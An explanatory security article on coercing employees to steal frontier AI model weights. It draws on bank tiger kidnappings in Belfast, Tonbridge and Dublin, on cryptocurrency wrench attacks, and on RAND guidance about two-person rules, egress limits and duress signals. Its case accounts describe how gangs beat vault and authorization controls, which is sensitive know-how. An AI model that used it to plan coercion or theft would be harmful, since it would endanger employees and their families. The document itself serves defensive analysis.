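# Coercion of key personnel as a route to stealing or sabotaging frontier AI models

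## How coercion gets past technical security

Coercion of key personnel can defeat a security system by threatening someone who is authorized to use it. The simplest case is an encrypted file, whose contents are scrambled so that only a person with the right key, a long secret number, can restore them. A thief who steals the file without the key can't read it, but may get the contents by finding the person who holds the key and threatening to hurt them unless they type it in.

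Guessing an encryption key is far harder than threatening someone who has it. A modern 256-bit key is one of about 10^77 possible numbers, and a machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about 10^51 years, on average, to find the right one. A longer key would make the search even slower, but it wouldn't make the person who holds the key any harder to threaten. Companies that build the most capable ("frontier") AI models have this problem on a large scale, because their most valuable asset is a set of files that some of their staff must be able to open, copy and change.

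Cryptographers have joked for decades about using coercion to get around encryption. In *Cryptography and the Law*, a thread on an internet discussion group, Wayner (1990) asked readers to imagine a police officer with a warrant, a seized hard disk and a suspect who refuses to give up the key. Marcus Ranum replied that the police would learn nothing "unless you resort to the rubber-hose technique of cryptanalysis" (codebreaking), which he explained meant beating the soles of someone's feet until they gave up the key. The Jargon File, a glossary of hacker slang, lists *rubber-hose cryptanalysis* as shorthand for any method of coercion.

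The image of the wrench came later, from the xkcd web comic *Security* (2009). In the first panel, two villains plan to crack a man's encrypted laptop with a million-dollar computer cluster, and fail. In the second, one hands the other a $5 wrench and tells him to drug the man and hit him with it until he gives up the password. The image spread so widely that Arcieri (2014), in *XKCD on rubber-hose crypto*, complained on a cryptography mailing list that people had stopped using the older term, "rubber-hose". *Investigating Wrench Attacks* (Ordekian, Atondo-Siu et al., 2024) traces the term "wrench attack" to the strip and defines it as physically targeting cryptocurrency owners, by force or the threat of force or harm, to take their holdings.

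In the drawing's less well-known hidden caption, xkcd adds that nobody really cares about this man's secrets. That is true of most laptops and is a large part of why most people are never threatened with a wrench for their passwords, but it is less reassuring for someone who can copy a frontier model.

Early evidence that anyone had used violence to get past encryption was thin. Schneier on Security's *Rubber-Hose Cryptanalysis* relays a report that Turkish police may have beaten a disk password out of a Ukrainian suspect, but the report is based on a joke that an American official allegedly made in a closed meeting. Cases from banking and cryptocurrency are much better documented. Cryptographers also take the threat seriously, and *Neuroscience meets cryptography* (Bojinov, Sanchez and colleagues, 2014) describes coercion as often the easiest way to defeat cryptography.

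### Where coercion begins and ends

Coercion means making a person act by threatening harm to them, to people close to them, or to their freedom, money or reputation. A coercer's leverage is whatever they can credibly threaten. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, calls this "extortion" in *Securing AI Model Weights*, and counts physical, legal and financial threats, including threats against friends and family. States have the most leverage because they can jail people, though RAND points out that even minor criminals can find out where someone lives.

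Coercion, bribery, deception, willing theft and carelessness can all lead to the same file being stolen. One way to tell them apart is by what would make the employee stop. A coerced employee would stop if the threat went away, and a bribed one if the money did. A deceived employee would stop on learning the truth, for example that the "demo product" someone paid them to try was an intruder's software. A willing thief is motivated by a grievance, a cause or a career plan, and would continue without any threat, payment or deception. A careless employee, such as one who leaves a password on a sticky note, doesn't intend to help a thief.

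Real cases shift from one of these to another. RAND describes an adversary who persuades an employee to take a small illegitimate step, such as copying a single file, by pretending that it hardly matters. The adversary then reveals that it mattered a great deal and threatens to turn the employee in unless they keep cooperating. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, describes the same shift. What began as a favour or a bribe becomes coercion, with the employee's own act as leverage. The study lists seduction separately, as a way to gain information and lasting access, but an affair can also end in a threat of exposure.

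This drift complicates ordinary deterrence. RAND suggests that companies might warn staff that they will aggressively prosecute any tampering with sensitive files, whether deliberate or negligent. That is sensible against a willing thief, but it makes an employee who has already done the small favour more afraid to confess, and the blackmailer relies on that fear. RAND also asks companies to make it easy and blameless to report a lost or stolen device. The same reasoning applies even more strongly to reporting a compromising favour.

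Official categories of insider threat don't fit coerced employees well. *Insider Threat Mitigation*, a page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. According to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026), insider threats may involve malicious conduct, negligence or unintentional actions. Someone who copies a file because a stranger is holding their child acts on purpose but without malice, so none of these labels fits. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* also has a category for insiders who collaborate with outsiders, but treats it as a subset of malicious threats. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*, the security executive Aviv Nahum says an insider can just as easily be "compromised,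 coerced, or completely unaware". The label matters because an investigator who assumes malice will look for debts and grudges and may find neither.

### What a coercive attack needs

A threat on its own gets the coercer nothing. The attack needs four things:

- a person with enough access to move or alter the asset, alone or with a few others
- leverage over that person, strong enough that they comply and stay quiet
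- an action that the person can actually complete, given the controls around them
- enough time to finish before anyone notices or the leverage fails.

Leverage can fail in several ways: police free a hostage, a threatened relative reaches safety, or an embarrassing secret comes out anyway.

Ordekian and colleagues' account of how wrench attacks fail gives some support for this list. Sometimes the victim owns no cryptocurrency and so has no access to exploit. Sometimes the victim refuses or hands over false credentials, so the leverage does not produce real compliance. An exchange may block the transfer, leaving a willing victim unable to complete the action, or the police may step in before the attackers have had enough time. These failures offer little reassurance, since most of the attacks in their data succeeded.

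Their definition excludes insider threats, and an employee's position differs from an owner's. A cryptocurrency owner who gives in loses their own savings, while an employee gives up the company's property and so has less reason to endure a beating to protect it. However, a company can put colleagues, machines and delays between its employee and the asset, which a lone owner seldom does. The attack fails if any one of the four conditions is missing, so the company does not have to rely on its employee's courage.

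### What there is to steal or damage

A trained AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers called model weights. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers to improve the model's outputs. The finished model produces its outputs by doing arithmetic on the weights, so anyone who copies them can run the model.

RAND concentrates on weights because they hold, in one object, the results of the computing power, data and research that make a model expensive. It cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models process. Those prices are old, but the gap between training and running costs makes theft attractive. A thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, though RAND thinks this is harder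 to protect and that a thief might infer it from the weights. With both, the thief can use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved during training. Developers save checkpoints so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. A late checkpoint may be nearly as useful to a thief as the finished model, and one from before safety training may answer dangerous requests that the finished model would refuse. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include old checkpoints among the extra copies of sensitive material that organisations may guard less carefully than the main copy.

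The training pipeline is the data, code, machines and approvals that produce a model. Someone who can change it can do harm by altering what the next model learns, so a coercer might want them to sabotage that model rather than steal a copy of an existing one.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that a brief conversation can be enough to convey some valuable research techniques. A threatened researcher could therefore reveal them by talking, and no control on a computer would prevent it. An employee can't pass on a terabyte of model weights that way and would have to use a computer, so technical controls might stop the theft.

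### What the usual controls do, and where they stop

Encryption protects weights on a stolen disk or an intercepted connection. But a company must decrypt a model to run it, so some people and programs must be able to trigger decryption. Access control determines which ones can, and who may read, change or copy what. RAND's benchmark for resisting insiders would allow at most 20 people to copy the weights. This cap reduces the number of employees worth threatening but makes each of the 20 a better target, so it works best when none of them can act alone.

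A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that stores a secret key and does the calculations with it internally, so the key never leaves the device. An employee who has never seen the key cannot be forced to reveal it. RAND warns that skilled state attackers can sometimes break into such devices physically, by drilling, freezing or disturbing their timing. More simply, a coercer can force an employee who has permission to decrypt data with the device to do so.

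A defence designed by Bojinov and colleagues has a similar limit. It uses a specially designed computer game to teach a person a secret pattern without the person consciously knowing it, so they cannot reveal it under threat. They can still reproduce the pattern at the keyboard, however, so a coercer who controls the circumstances can make them log in.

Multi-party authorization requires two or more people to approve a sensitive step, so a single coerced engineer can request it but cannot complete it. RAND recommends this for changes to sensitive code, and recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve each full copy of the weights. The protection depends on the approvers' independence. A coercer may threaten two people, or the engineer may give a plausible story to a colleague, who then approves the request as routine. RAND also stresses that nobody should be able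 to bypass the rule, for instance through a "force submit" function.

Other controls slow theft down. An egress limit, for example, caps how fast data can leave a protected system. RAND gives the example of a researcher with a quota of one gigabyte a month, who would need more than 80 years to remove a one-terabyte model. Compressed or partial weights would take less time to remove and may still be useful to a thief, so RAND advises setting limits with that in mind. The theft could still take years, and few threats stay credible for that long.

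### Why monitoring struggles

Much security monitoring looks for impostors, who tend to log in from an unfamiliar laptop, from the wrong country or at four in the morning. A coerced employee uses their own login, device and security key. Even their stated reason may be true. An engineer who moves checkpoints every week may really have a transfer to make that day, and the coercer needs only one extra copy. Security Magazine notes that when someone uses legitimate credentials, it is very hard to tell malice from a mistake or a compromised account. Stronger authentication does not help, because it verifies who is acting but not whether that person is free to refuse.

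RAND recommends automated alerts for jumps in data volume, odd traffic patterns and unusually long connections, which can catch a coerced employee who has to do something unusual. They are much less effective against an action that is part of the employee's job. Suppose staff make 10,000 legitimate accesses to sensitive systems each month and the software wrongly flags one percent of them. Reviewers then face 100 false alarms a month, while a coerced access may come once in several years, or never, so they will be used to closing alerts if one does come.

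Colleagues may notice warning signs that software misses. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data out, which found that people had seen worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 percent of cases. That is a reason to train staff to report concerns, but colleagues would probably detect coercion less often. A disgruntled employee may show signs for months, while someone whose family was taken hostage the night before has every reason to act normally, and colleagues have only a morning to notice.

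A coerced employee is often the only person inside the company who knows about the coercion. Some organisations therefore give staff a duress signal, a hidden way to raise the alarm while appearing to comply. When someone is being held hostage, an employee will use the signal only if they trust the people who receive it not to get the hostage killed.

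## Bank staff forced to empty their own vaults

Banks have dealt with this kind of hostage-taking since at least the 1970s. It is usually called tiger kidnapping, because the criminals watch their victims first, as a tiger stalks its prey. They then hold a hostage to force someone else, usually an employee, to commit a crime. They want a member of the hostage's family to go to work and hand over the employer's money, whereas an ordinary kidnapper demands the family's own.

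Good locks and alarms make the method attractive. IFSEC Insider's *Eye of the tiger* (2008), which sets out an analysis by the security consultancy Control Risks, describes gangs that made an employee explain a building's security features and then went in alone. Most of those gangs failed because they couldn't switch off the alarms or open the safes without the employee. Control Risks also found that supervisors, office managers and counter clerks, who need regular access to cash, faced more risk than senior managers.

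### The Northern Bank robbery

In the week before Christmas 2004, the vaults at the Northern Bank's cash centre in central Belfast were unusually full. Opening them required two keyholders. On the night of Sunday 19 December, a gang seized the two men due to work Monday's late shift, a manager and a younger colleague, along with their families. By Monday evening the gang had about £26.5 million.

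Most of the timeline comes from *Northern Bank accused changed rota, trial hears*, an Irish Times report of the prosecution's opening speech at the younger official's 2008 trial. Prosecutors accused him of helping the gang, which he denied, and the court acquitted him. However, much of their chronology rests on security cameras and other witnesses.

At about 10pm on Sunday, men took over the younger official's home, where he was with his parents, his brother and his brother's girlfriend. They collected the mobile phones, disconnected the landline and said nobody would get hurt if everyone obeyed. They told him to bring his work clothes and drove him away. The gang let his family cook and go to bed, and had them contact anyone who might miss them the next day.

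That same evening, men dressed as police officers came to the manager's house in rural County Down on the pretext that a relative had been in an accident. Once inside, they put a gun to his head, tied up the couple and asked about panic buttons. They knew he had been to a lecture on kidnapping the week before, and told him to forget it. They said they would kill his wife if he did anything except follow orders, and then drove her away.

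The gang brought the younger man to the manager's house and told both men what to do the next day. On Monday the two men arrived at work separately, each with a mobile phone on which the gang could reach him.

For most of the day nothing visibly happened. The younger official went out a couple of times in the afternoon, once to collect a Christmas present from a jeweller. The prosecutor suggested that this was surprising for someone under pressure. But the gang holding his parents wanted an ordinary working day, and he may have been following its instructions.

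At 6.19pm cameras recorded him leaving the bank with a holdall he had filled with £100 notes on the gang's instructions. He handed the cash to someone at a bus stop, made a phone call and was back by 6.28pm. The Irish Times' *IRA emerged as chief suspect in £26.5m Northern Bank robbery* puts the contents at about £1 million. The trip looks like a test of whether police were watching, in which the gang risked losing only one bag and one courier.

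The robbers took the rest of the cash out over about two hours. A van that looked like an ordinary security van drove into the cash centre, picked up a load, and came back 15 minutes later for another. Then one of the robbers told the two officials they could go.

They drove to the younger man's home, where the manager expected to find his wife, but she wasn't there. The men guarding the family left at 10.15pm and told them not to call the police before 11pm. When the manager reached his own house, the security forces were already waiting for him. The gang had released his wife in a forest park, and she had found her way to a nearby house and raised the alarm. Police therefore learned of the robbery about a day after it began, after the money was gone, and apparently from a hostage rather than the bank. Northern Ireland's chief constable blamed the Provisional IRA, a republican paramilitary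 group, which denied it.

The two officials followed the two-person rule fully, but the gang was coercing both men, so neither could refuse. They were authorised to open the vault, and they opened it with valid keys during a shift they were both scheduled to work.

Requiring two keyholders did make the crime harder. *Ireland the latest tiger kidnapping trend* (2006), from the risk-intelligence firm RANE, recommends two-person access to vaults because it forces kidnappers to run two operations at once or pick another target. The Belfast gang had already shown that a large enough group could run both operations. It involved up to 20 people, according to The Irish Times, and it had to know in advance which two keyholders would be working together. Prosecutors built their case partly on a late change to the rota, but the case ended in an acquittal, and how the gang knew remains unsettled. An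 organisation that relies on two approvers should treat information about who is paired with whom as sensitive.

### Cancelling the stolen notes

Commercial banks in Northern Ireland issue their own sterling notes, and more than half of the money stolen from the Northern Bank was in notes it had issued. This gave the bank a remedy that few robbery victims have. Early in 2005 it announced that it would withdraw its notes of £10 and above and issue new ones in different colours.

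An honest customer with a few old notes could spend them or swap them at a counter. A gang with millions had to either bring in large sums and face questions from staff who were expecting them to try, or pass small amounts through many people before shops began to refuse the old design. Each helper would want a share and might talk to the police. The notes that had never circulated were even riskier, because the bank could identify them by serial number.

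The recall made the stolen money less valuable but not worthless. Notes from other banks kept their value, and the gang had some weeks to spend or launder the rest before the new design appeared. Police recovered only a small part of the money.

The remedy worked at all because the victim had issued the stolen asset and could stop honouring it. A company can't do this with stolen model weights, because the copy will still work just as well.

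### Tonbridge and Dublin

Two later robberies involved different controls and went wrong in different places.

| | Northern Bank, Belfast, 2004 | Securitas, Tonbridge, 2006 | Bank of Ireland, Dublin, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount taken | About £26.5 million | About £53 million | About €7.6 million |
| Who was coerced | Two keyholders, through their families | The depot manager, through his wife and child, then 14 staff at gunpoint | A junior employee, through his girlfriend and two others |
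| Main control | Two keyholders for the vault | A control-room operator who admitted people | Agreed procedures for alerting police |
| Followed? | Yes, under duress | The operator admitted his manager and a false policeman | No, according to the justice minister |
| When police learned | Late that evening, after the cash had gone | Half an hour after the gang left | After the handover |
| Recovered | A small part | About £21 million | Disputed |

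In Tonbridge, Kent, the gang needed to coerce only one person to get into the depot. *Five men convicted of £53m heist* (Judd, 2008) describes how two men posing as police officers stopped the depot manager's car at about 6.30pm on 21 February 2006. Others used a false report of an accident to collect his wife and child at 8.40pm, much as in County Down. In the early hours, the gang took all three to the depot.

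The operator in the control room had worked there for four months. He told the court that he let the manager in, noticed the "policeman" beside him and assumed that something had happened elsewhere on the site, until he saw the gun (KentOnline, *Securitas depot worker*, 2007). The entry control depended on a new employee's willingness to stop his own boss and question a man in police uniform. Once inside, the manager told his colleagues to do as they were told because the man had his wife and child, so the seniority that would normally protect the depot helped the robbers.

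The gang also had a willing insider, who had joined the company about two months before the raid and filmed the site with a hidden camera. They still kidnapped the manager to get in, which fits Control Risks' finding that knowledge of a building's security is seldom enough.

KentOnline's *Securitas raiders 'left £154m behind at depot'* (2007) reports that the robbers took £52,996,760 in 66 minutes and left almost £154 million behind because their lorry was full. Only the bulk of the banknotes limited the loss, and nobody had planned it as a safeguard. KentOnline's *Securitas worker tried to thwart £53m raiders* (2007) reports that one worker tried to slow the loading by driving a forklift truck onto the lorry's tail lift, where he knew it would be hard to remove, but the robbers pushed it off the side.

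Before leaving, the robbers locked the staff and the manager's family in cash cages and warned, "We know where you live." The manager did not call the police at once because he feared the robbers would come back. His child squeezed out between the bars, and the manager raised the alarm at 3.14am. The threat had continued to deter him for half an hour after the robbers left. The 11pm deadline in Belfast was meant to have the same effect.

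Police recovered about £21 million. BBC's *Man jailed over £53m Securitas raid refused parole* reports that £32 million was never found, and Kent Police still described the case as a live investigation in February 2026. The money belonged to the Bank of England. The Independent's *Armed gang steals up to £40m after depot chief is abducted* reported that Securitas quickly repaid an initial £25 million and that the Bank began to review how it stored banknotes.

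On 27 February 2009, a gang held three hostages and forced a 24-year-old employee to carry €7.6 million out of the Bank of Ireland's cash centre at College Green, Dublin. The Irish police heard about the robbery only after he had handed over the money. Dermot Ahern, then justice minister, criticised the bank for ignoring established protocols.

Pat Rabbitte, an opposition member of the lower house of Ireland's parliament, asked how an employee under duress could have had such easy access to so much cash (Oireachtas, *Dáil Éireann debate*, 2009). Ahern declined to discuss a case before the courts, but conceded a general concern that perhaps one or two people in a bank could get access to large sums. Rabbitte also said that police briefings had suggested a large sum had been recovered, when he understood that officers had found only a limited amount. Ahern did not say how much they had found.

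Following the protocol might have brought the police in sooner, but a junior employee would still have been able to get millions of euros out of the building.

### What banks and police changed

Three days after the Dublin raid, senior Garda officers met officials from the main banks to discuss protocols, according to an opposition speech recorded in Oireachtas (2009). Another raid followed that November. In the same week, Ahern and the Garda Commissioner met the banks' chief executives. Ahern told the Dáil that further measures would include limiting access to cash and having local officers visit bank premises regularly, but he refused to disclose the rest.

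The Garda keeps the protocols secret, though the Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann Debate* (2011) outlines them. Banks and police set up crisis management teams and follow agreed steps that prioritise the hostages' safe return over arrests. Police also advise banks on staff members' personal security and on how to move, store and distribute cash.

The most contested part of the protocols was the expectation that somebody would alert the police early. Ahern argued that early warning had made successful operations possible and that the protocols had worked wherever people complied with them. He thought kidnappings would stop only when they stopped succeeding. Jerry Buttimer, an opposition senator, said Ahern was living in a fantasy world. In The Irish Times' *Minister criticised over stance on tiger raids*, he objects that nobody with a gun to their own and their children's heads at 6.15 in the morning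 would follow protocols.

Ahern's evidence doesn't really settle this. Employees who manage to give an early warning may be the ones whose captors watched them less closely or made less frightening threats. If so, their cases would have gone better anyway, and we can learn little from them about what would have happened if the others had tried to call.

Banks can avoid some of this difficulty by taking the decision away from the employee. In November 2010 the minister told the Oireachtas (2010) that banks needed systems that stopped staff under duress from reaching large amounts of cash. Hostage-takers who know about such a system also have less reason to target the employee.

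Control Risks reached a similar conclusion from British cases and saw limited value in two common safeguards, time locks and two-person rules. A time lock keeps a safe shut until a set hour, whoever has the key. That helps against a burglar at 3am or a robber who must leave within minutes, but a gang with hostages can wait until the safe opens, and the Belfast gang waited through a whole working day. Control Risks also thought that requiring two people on the same site was less effective than it looked, because kidnappers could choose an employee able to persuade colleagues to help.

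Control Risks preferred to put the second or third approver off-site, with a clear procedure for signalling duress. Robbers inside a depot can't physically threaten someone in another city, and they may not know who that person is. Control Risks also wanted contract guards to report to a manager at their own company rather than to the site manager, so that a coerced site manager couldn't order them to assist. That advice would have been useful at Tonbridge, where the manager's authority got the first robber in. However, Control Risks sells security advice, and the ranking in its article is a judgement drawn from case studies, with no failure rates for the controls compared.

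The British Post Office's security manual (January 2008) combined delays with small cash holdings. Staff could hand out only enough money for the first 60 to 90 minutes of business. A branch with two time-locked safes kept that working cash in one and the bulk in the other, which opened 45 minutes after the branch did. Robbers who forced their way in before opening time could reach little cash, and to get the rest they had to stay while customers arrived.

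At its larger, directly run branches, two keyholders opened up, and one stayed outside until the other gave the all-clear. A cleaner who arrived first had to phone a duty officer at a fixed time and use an agreed form of words. If the wording was wrong, the officer called the police. If no call came within five minutes, the officer rang the branch. The officer then called the police unless someone gave the right answer, so a captive cleaner could raise the alarm by not phoning or answering.

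The manual told staff to put human life first, and also warned that failing to apply mandatory procedures could count as a serious breach of contract. Both are understandable, but an employee with a gang in the house has to weigh one against the other, and may worry afterwards about admitting which one they didn't follow.

Training is the hardest change to judge. Control Risks called regular, interactive briefings the most effective way to make staff understand the threat. Yet the Belfast manager had attended such a lecture a week before the robbery, and the gang knew about it. The Tonbridge operator remembered a poster telling staff not to be heroes and chose to protect himself. Nobody died in any of the three robberies, and training may have helped with that, but it did not prevent the thefts.

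### Whether tiger kidnappings declined

The British figures cover the years before most of these changes. Control Risks counted seven cases in 2001 and 20 in 2006. *Eye of the tiger* calls this a 100 percent increase, but it is 186 percent. StrategicRisk quotes Control Risks as reporting a 300 percent rise between 2003 and 2006, which would mean about five cases in 2003. It also reports a 1,500 percent rise in Belgium, with 29 cases against banks in 2006. Increases from two or three cases can easily produce percentages this large. Control Risks also notes that many planned kidnappings never go ahead, so the count of completed ones misses part of the activity. Without British figures after 2006 for comparison, these figures can't show whether the changes worked.

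Ireland has a longer series, or rather several. Successive ministers gave the Dáil different numbers for the same years:

| Year | Stated November 2009 | Stated May 2010 | Stated November 2010 | Stated November 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2006 | 9 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2007 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 2008 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2009 | 5 (part year) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2010 | – | 2 (part year) | 5 (part year) | 8 |
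| 2011 | – | – | – | 7 |
| 2012 | – | – | – | 1 |
| 2013 | – | – | – | 2 (part year) |

Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. The nine events that Ahern gave for 2006 included unsuccessful ones. The Oireachtas (2010) record for May refers simply to tiger kidnappings, while the November answer covers staff of financial institutions and their relatives. The last column, from the Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann Debate* (2013), includes only incidents involving staff of companies that had signed up to the protocols. Political estimates were much higher. After the College Green robbery, the opposition politician Charlie Flanagan spoke of almost one kidnapping a week, in a year for which the Garda eventually counted six.

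Only the 2013 series runs past the changes of 2009, and it shows no immediate benefit from them. Incidents averaged three a year from 2005 to 2008 and seven a year from 2009 to 2011, before dropping in 2012.

That drop is probably too large to be luck. If the underlying rate had stayed at seven a year and the kidnappings were independent, the chance of one or none in 2012 would have been e⁻⁷ × (1 + 7), or about 0.7 percent. This overstates the evidence a little, because 2012 was singled out after the fact as the lowest year. Kidnappings by the same gang also aren't independent, so arresting a single gang could cut the national total sharply.

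The figures can't separate the effect of better bank security from other possible causes, such as arrests. Ireland had also passed laws targeting organised gangs and allowing covert surveillance evidence in court. And criminals may have moved on to other victims. Professional Security's *Tiger kidnap warning* reports that Control Risks expected a shift towards softer targets within banking and towards cash-rich shops. The 2013 count would not include a kidnapping at a supermarket that had never signed the protocols.

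General crime statistics don't show how common these kidnappings are. In November 2009, an opposition speaker cited an 86 percent annual rise in kidnappings as evidence of failure, but that category covers much more than coerced employees. The Journal notes that abductions often arise from custody disputes, and that a later jump in the total came mostly from false imprisonment. The same article mentions a family in Artane, Dublin, taken hostage in a tiger kidnapping the previous December, so the crime was still happening in the mid-2010s.

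A better test would compare the money lost per incident before and after a bank limited what its staff could access, because the limits were meant to reduce losses even when a kidnapping went ahead. But the Garda's policy was not to disclose how much the kidnappers took.

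## Kidnapping of people who hold cryptocurrency keys

Cryptocurrency owners can often send away everything they have from a phone, whereas a bank can limit how much money one employee can reach. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies record who owns what on a blockchain, a ledger that thousands of computers hold and check together. An owner spends coins by using a secret private key to put a digital signature on a transfer. If the signature is valid, the computers add the transfer to the ledger, usually within minutes, and they have no way to check whether the owner signed freely.

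Olejnik points out in *Physical attacks on crypto holders* that a thief only has to force the victim to transfer the cryptocurrency, because no bank is involved. Ordekian and colleagues note that it is difficult to force someone to make a very large bank payment, while cryptocurrencies don't limit the size of a single transfer.

Attackers can also exploit this weakness through deception. *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (Yavas and Brömme, 2026) describes the theft of about $1.5 billion in February 2025 from Bybit, an exchange that trades and stores cryptocurrency for customers. The signatures were valid and the blockchain worked as designed, but attackers had tampered with the software that Bybit's authorised signers used, which misled the signers about the transfers they were approving.

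Nobody can cancel a bitcoin transfer once it is on the ledger, but companies can sometimes stop the thief from spending the money. An exchange can freeze stolen coins that arrive in a customer's account. Some issuers of stablecoins, which are tokens meant to keep the value of a dollar, can freeze them wherever they are, much as the Northern Bank stopped honouring its old notes.

### The kidnapping of David Balland

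The French company Ledger makes hardware wallets, small devices that sign transfers without revealing the private key. Early on 21 January 2025, kidnappers took Ledger co-founder David Balland and his wife from their home near Vierzon, south of Paris. Sifted's *Ledger founder David Balland released after kidnapping in France* (2025) reports that they separated the couple immediately. Howcroft's report for Reuters cites a prosecutors' statement that the kidnappers drove Balland to another address and held him there.

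The kidnappers then contacted Eric Larchevêque, another Ledger co-founder. ForkLog, citing the newspaper Le Parisien, reported that they demanded €10 million in cryptocurrency. To hurry the payment, they cut off one of Balland's fingers and sent Larchevêque a video of it.

The GIGN, an elite unit of the French gendarmerie, took over the negotiations. Investigators let Larchevêque send part of the ransom, which kept the talks going and helped them trace the kidnappers. A blockchain payment doesn't reveal the recipient's physical location, so the continuing contact was probably at least as useful as the transfer. According to the *2025 Skynet Wrench Attacks Report*, by the blockchain security company CertiK, the kidnappers had tried to avoid being traced by sending the video from a Southeast Asian WhatsApp number through a service that masks a user's location.

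The GIGN freed Balland the day after the abduction, in an operation that CertiK says involved 230 GIGN officers. Fortune (2025) reports that police found his wife hours later, tied up in a van. DL News' *Ledger co-founder kidnapped and freed in France* reports ten arrests.

The Paris prosecutor said investigators had traced, frozen and seized almost all of the ransom that Larchevêque had paid. He had paid only part of the €10 million demanded, and the prosecutor did not say how much. After his release, Balland shared a screenshot of the kidnappers' wallet that showed 27 failed attempts to withdraw money.

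The kidnappers needed someone they weren't holding to pay them, and that person could talk to the police. The Belfast gang had avoided this problem by controlling both keyholders and their families until the cash was gone. When robbers force a cryptocurrency owner to sign a transaction at home, the owner is in a similar position to the Belfast keyholders, because people outside may not know about the robbery until it is over.

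### Attacks on executives and relatives since then

In May 2025 kidnappers seized a man from a Paris street. His son had made a fortune in cryptocurrency. They held the father in a house 35 miles away and cut off one of his fingers, as Balland's kidnappers had done, then sent the son a video and demanded millions of euros. French police freed the father after two days and arrested seven people aged 18 to 30 (Fortune, 2025).

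The Block's *More than $30 million stolen in violent crypto attacks in 2026* (2026) mentions a botched home invasion in February 2026 that targeted the head of Binance France, the French arm of the world's largest crypto exchange. Police later arrested three suspects.

Attackers increasingly target the holder's family or acquaintances. Almost no attacks were aimed at them in 2021, but by early 2026 between 25 and 30 percent were, and in France more than 40 percent, according to figures in the same article from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. In April 2026 armed intruders in north-west France tied up a mother, her two children and two grandparents for hours and forced a transfer of about $820,000.

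### How many attacks there are

Jameson Lopp, a security engineer who co-founded a company that helps people store bitcoin, has kept a public list of physical attacks on cryptocurrency holders for about a decade. In an interview, *Unchained Physical Attacks Are on the Rise*, he says he keeps it partly because he is on it himself. In 2017, extortionists tricked armed police into raiding his home.

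His list contains incidents that became public, mostly through news reports. CertiK also counts only public incidents, and requires evidence such as court documents, police statements, reputable reporting or a victim's public testimony. Its definition covers anyone whom attackers force to hand over coins or credentials, or use to pressure a third party.

The table gives Lopp's counts as journalists reported them at the time. The 2021 count comes from Cointelegraph's *Bitcoin 'wrench attacks' on track to double its worst year* (2025), the 2023 and 2024 counts from Fortune (2025), the 2025 count from The Block's *'A record year for wrench attacks'* (2026), and the early 2026 count from DL News' *Why wrench attacks continue to rock crypto industry* (2026). CertiK's latest figure comes from its *Intel3D H1 2026 Wrench Attacks* (2026).

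| Year | Lopp's list | CertiK |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 36 | – |
| 2023 | 18 | – |
| 2024 | 24 | 41 |
| 2025 | About 70 | 72 |
| 2026 | 11 (to 9 February) | 52 (to 30 June) |

The two counts for 2025 are close, but both rely on public reports, so they aren't independent. The gap for 2024 is at least partly due to timing. Lopp's count of 24 dates from February 2025, and old attacks keep coming to light. Garcia (2026), for instance, describes an attack from the very end of 2024 whose details became public in March 2026. The attackers allegedly doused an influencer's father in petrol and forced him into the boot of a car. CertiK has also revised its count for the first half of 2025 from 37 to 39.

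CertiK's headline for 2026 is a 33 percent rise on the first half of 2025. Splitting the total by country gives a different picture:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CertiK, worldwide | 39 | 52 | +33% |
| CertiK, France | 10 | 33 | +230% |
| CertiK, everywhere else | 29 | 19 | −34% |
| French interior minister, France | 45 | 77 | +71% |

Outside France, recorded attacks fell by about a third. In France, the minister's figures rose much less steeply than CertiK's. CertiK's count was 22 percent of the minister's in the first half of 2025 and 43 percent a year later. The minister may define these attacks more broadly, but if his definition stayed the same, much of the apparent surge in France came from a larger share of attacks becoming public.

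The increase was also uneven within the year. CertiK recorded 35 attacks worldwide in the first quarter of 2026 and 17 in the second, the same number as in the second quarter of 2025. The company suggests police pressure, better security and late reporting as possible reasons for the drop, but can't say which of them mattered.

A rise in attacks does not necessarily mean that each owner faces more risk, because the number of owners has grown too. CryptoPotato's *Crypto 'Wrench Attacks' Are Rising, And Getting More Violent* reports that the investor Haseeb Qureshi compared attacks with the number of people using Coinbase, a large American exchange. That number grew from about 2 million a month in 2015 to roughly 120 million in 2025. Attacks per user have recently risen to about their 2021 level but are still well below their level before 2019. This is less reassuring for a founder or a well-known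 investor than for an ordinary user, because most of those 120 million people own too little to be worth kidnapping, and the number who own enough has probably grown more slowly.

Estimates of losses depend heavily on what they include. Chainalysis counts about $30 million that attackers obtained in the first half of 2026, against $58 million in all of 2025. *Violent Physical Crypto Thefts Surge to $30m in Losses* (Muncaster, 2026) calls this a surge, but doubling the half-year figure gives only $60 million, about the same as in 2025. Adding ransom demands, blocked transfers and money later recovered brings the half-year total to $107 million. CertiK's $124 million is also a broader total of this kind.

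### What researchers found in earlier cases

Ordekian and colleagues, whose 2024 study covers attacks up to October 2023, tried to get around the limits of news reports by using three sources. They took most of their news articles from Lopp's list and kept only the 105 of 147 incidents that met their definition of a wrench attack. They interviewed ten victims and experts, who described 11 attacks. They also searched about 110 million posts on 36 underground forums, where they found nothing, and 45 million on a bitcoin forum, where they found three accounts by victims.

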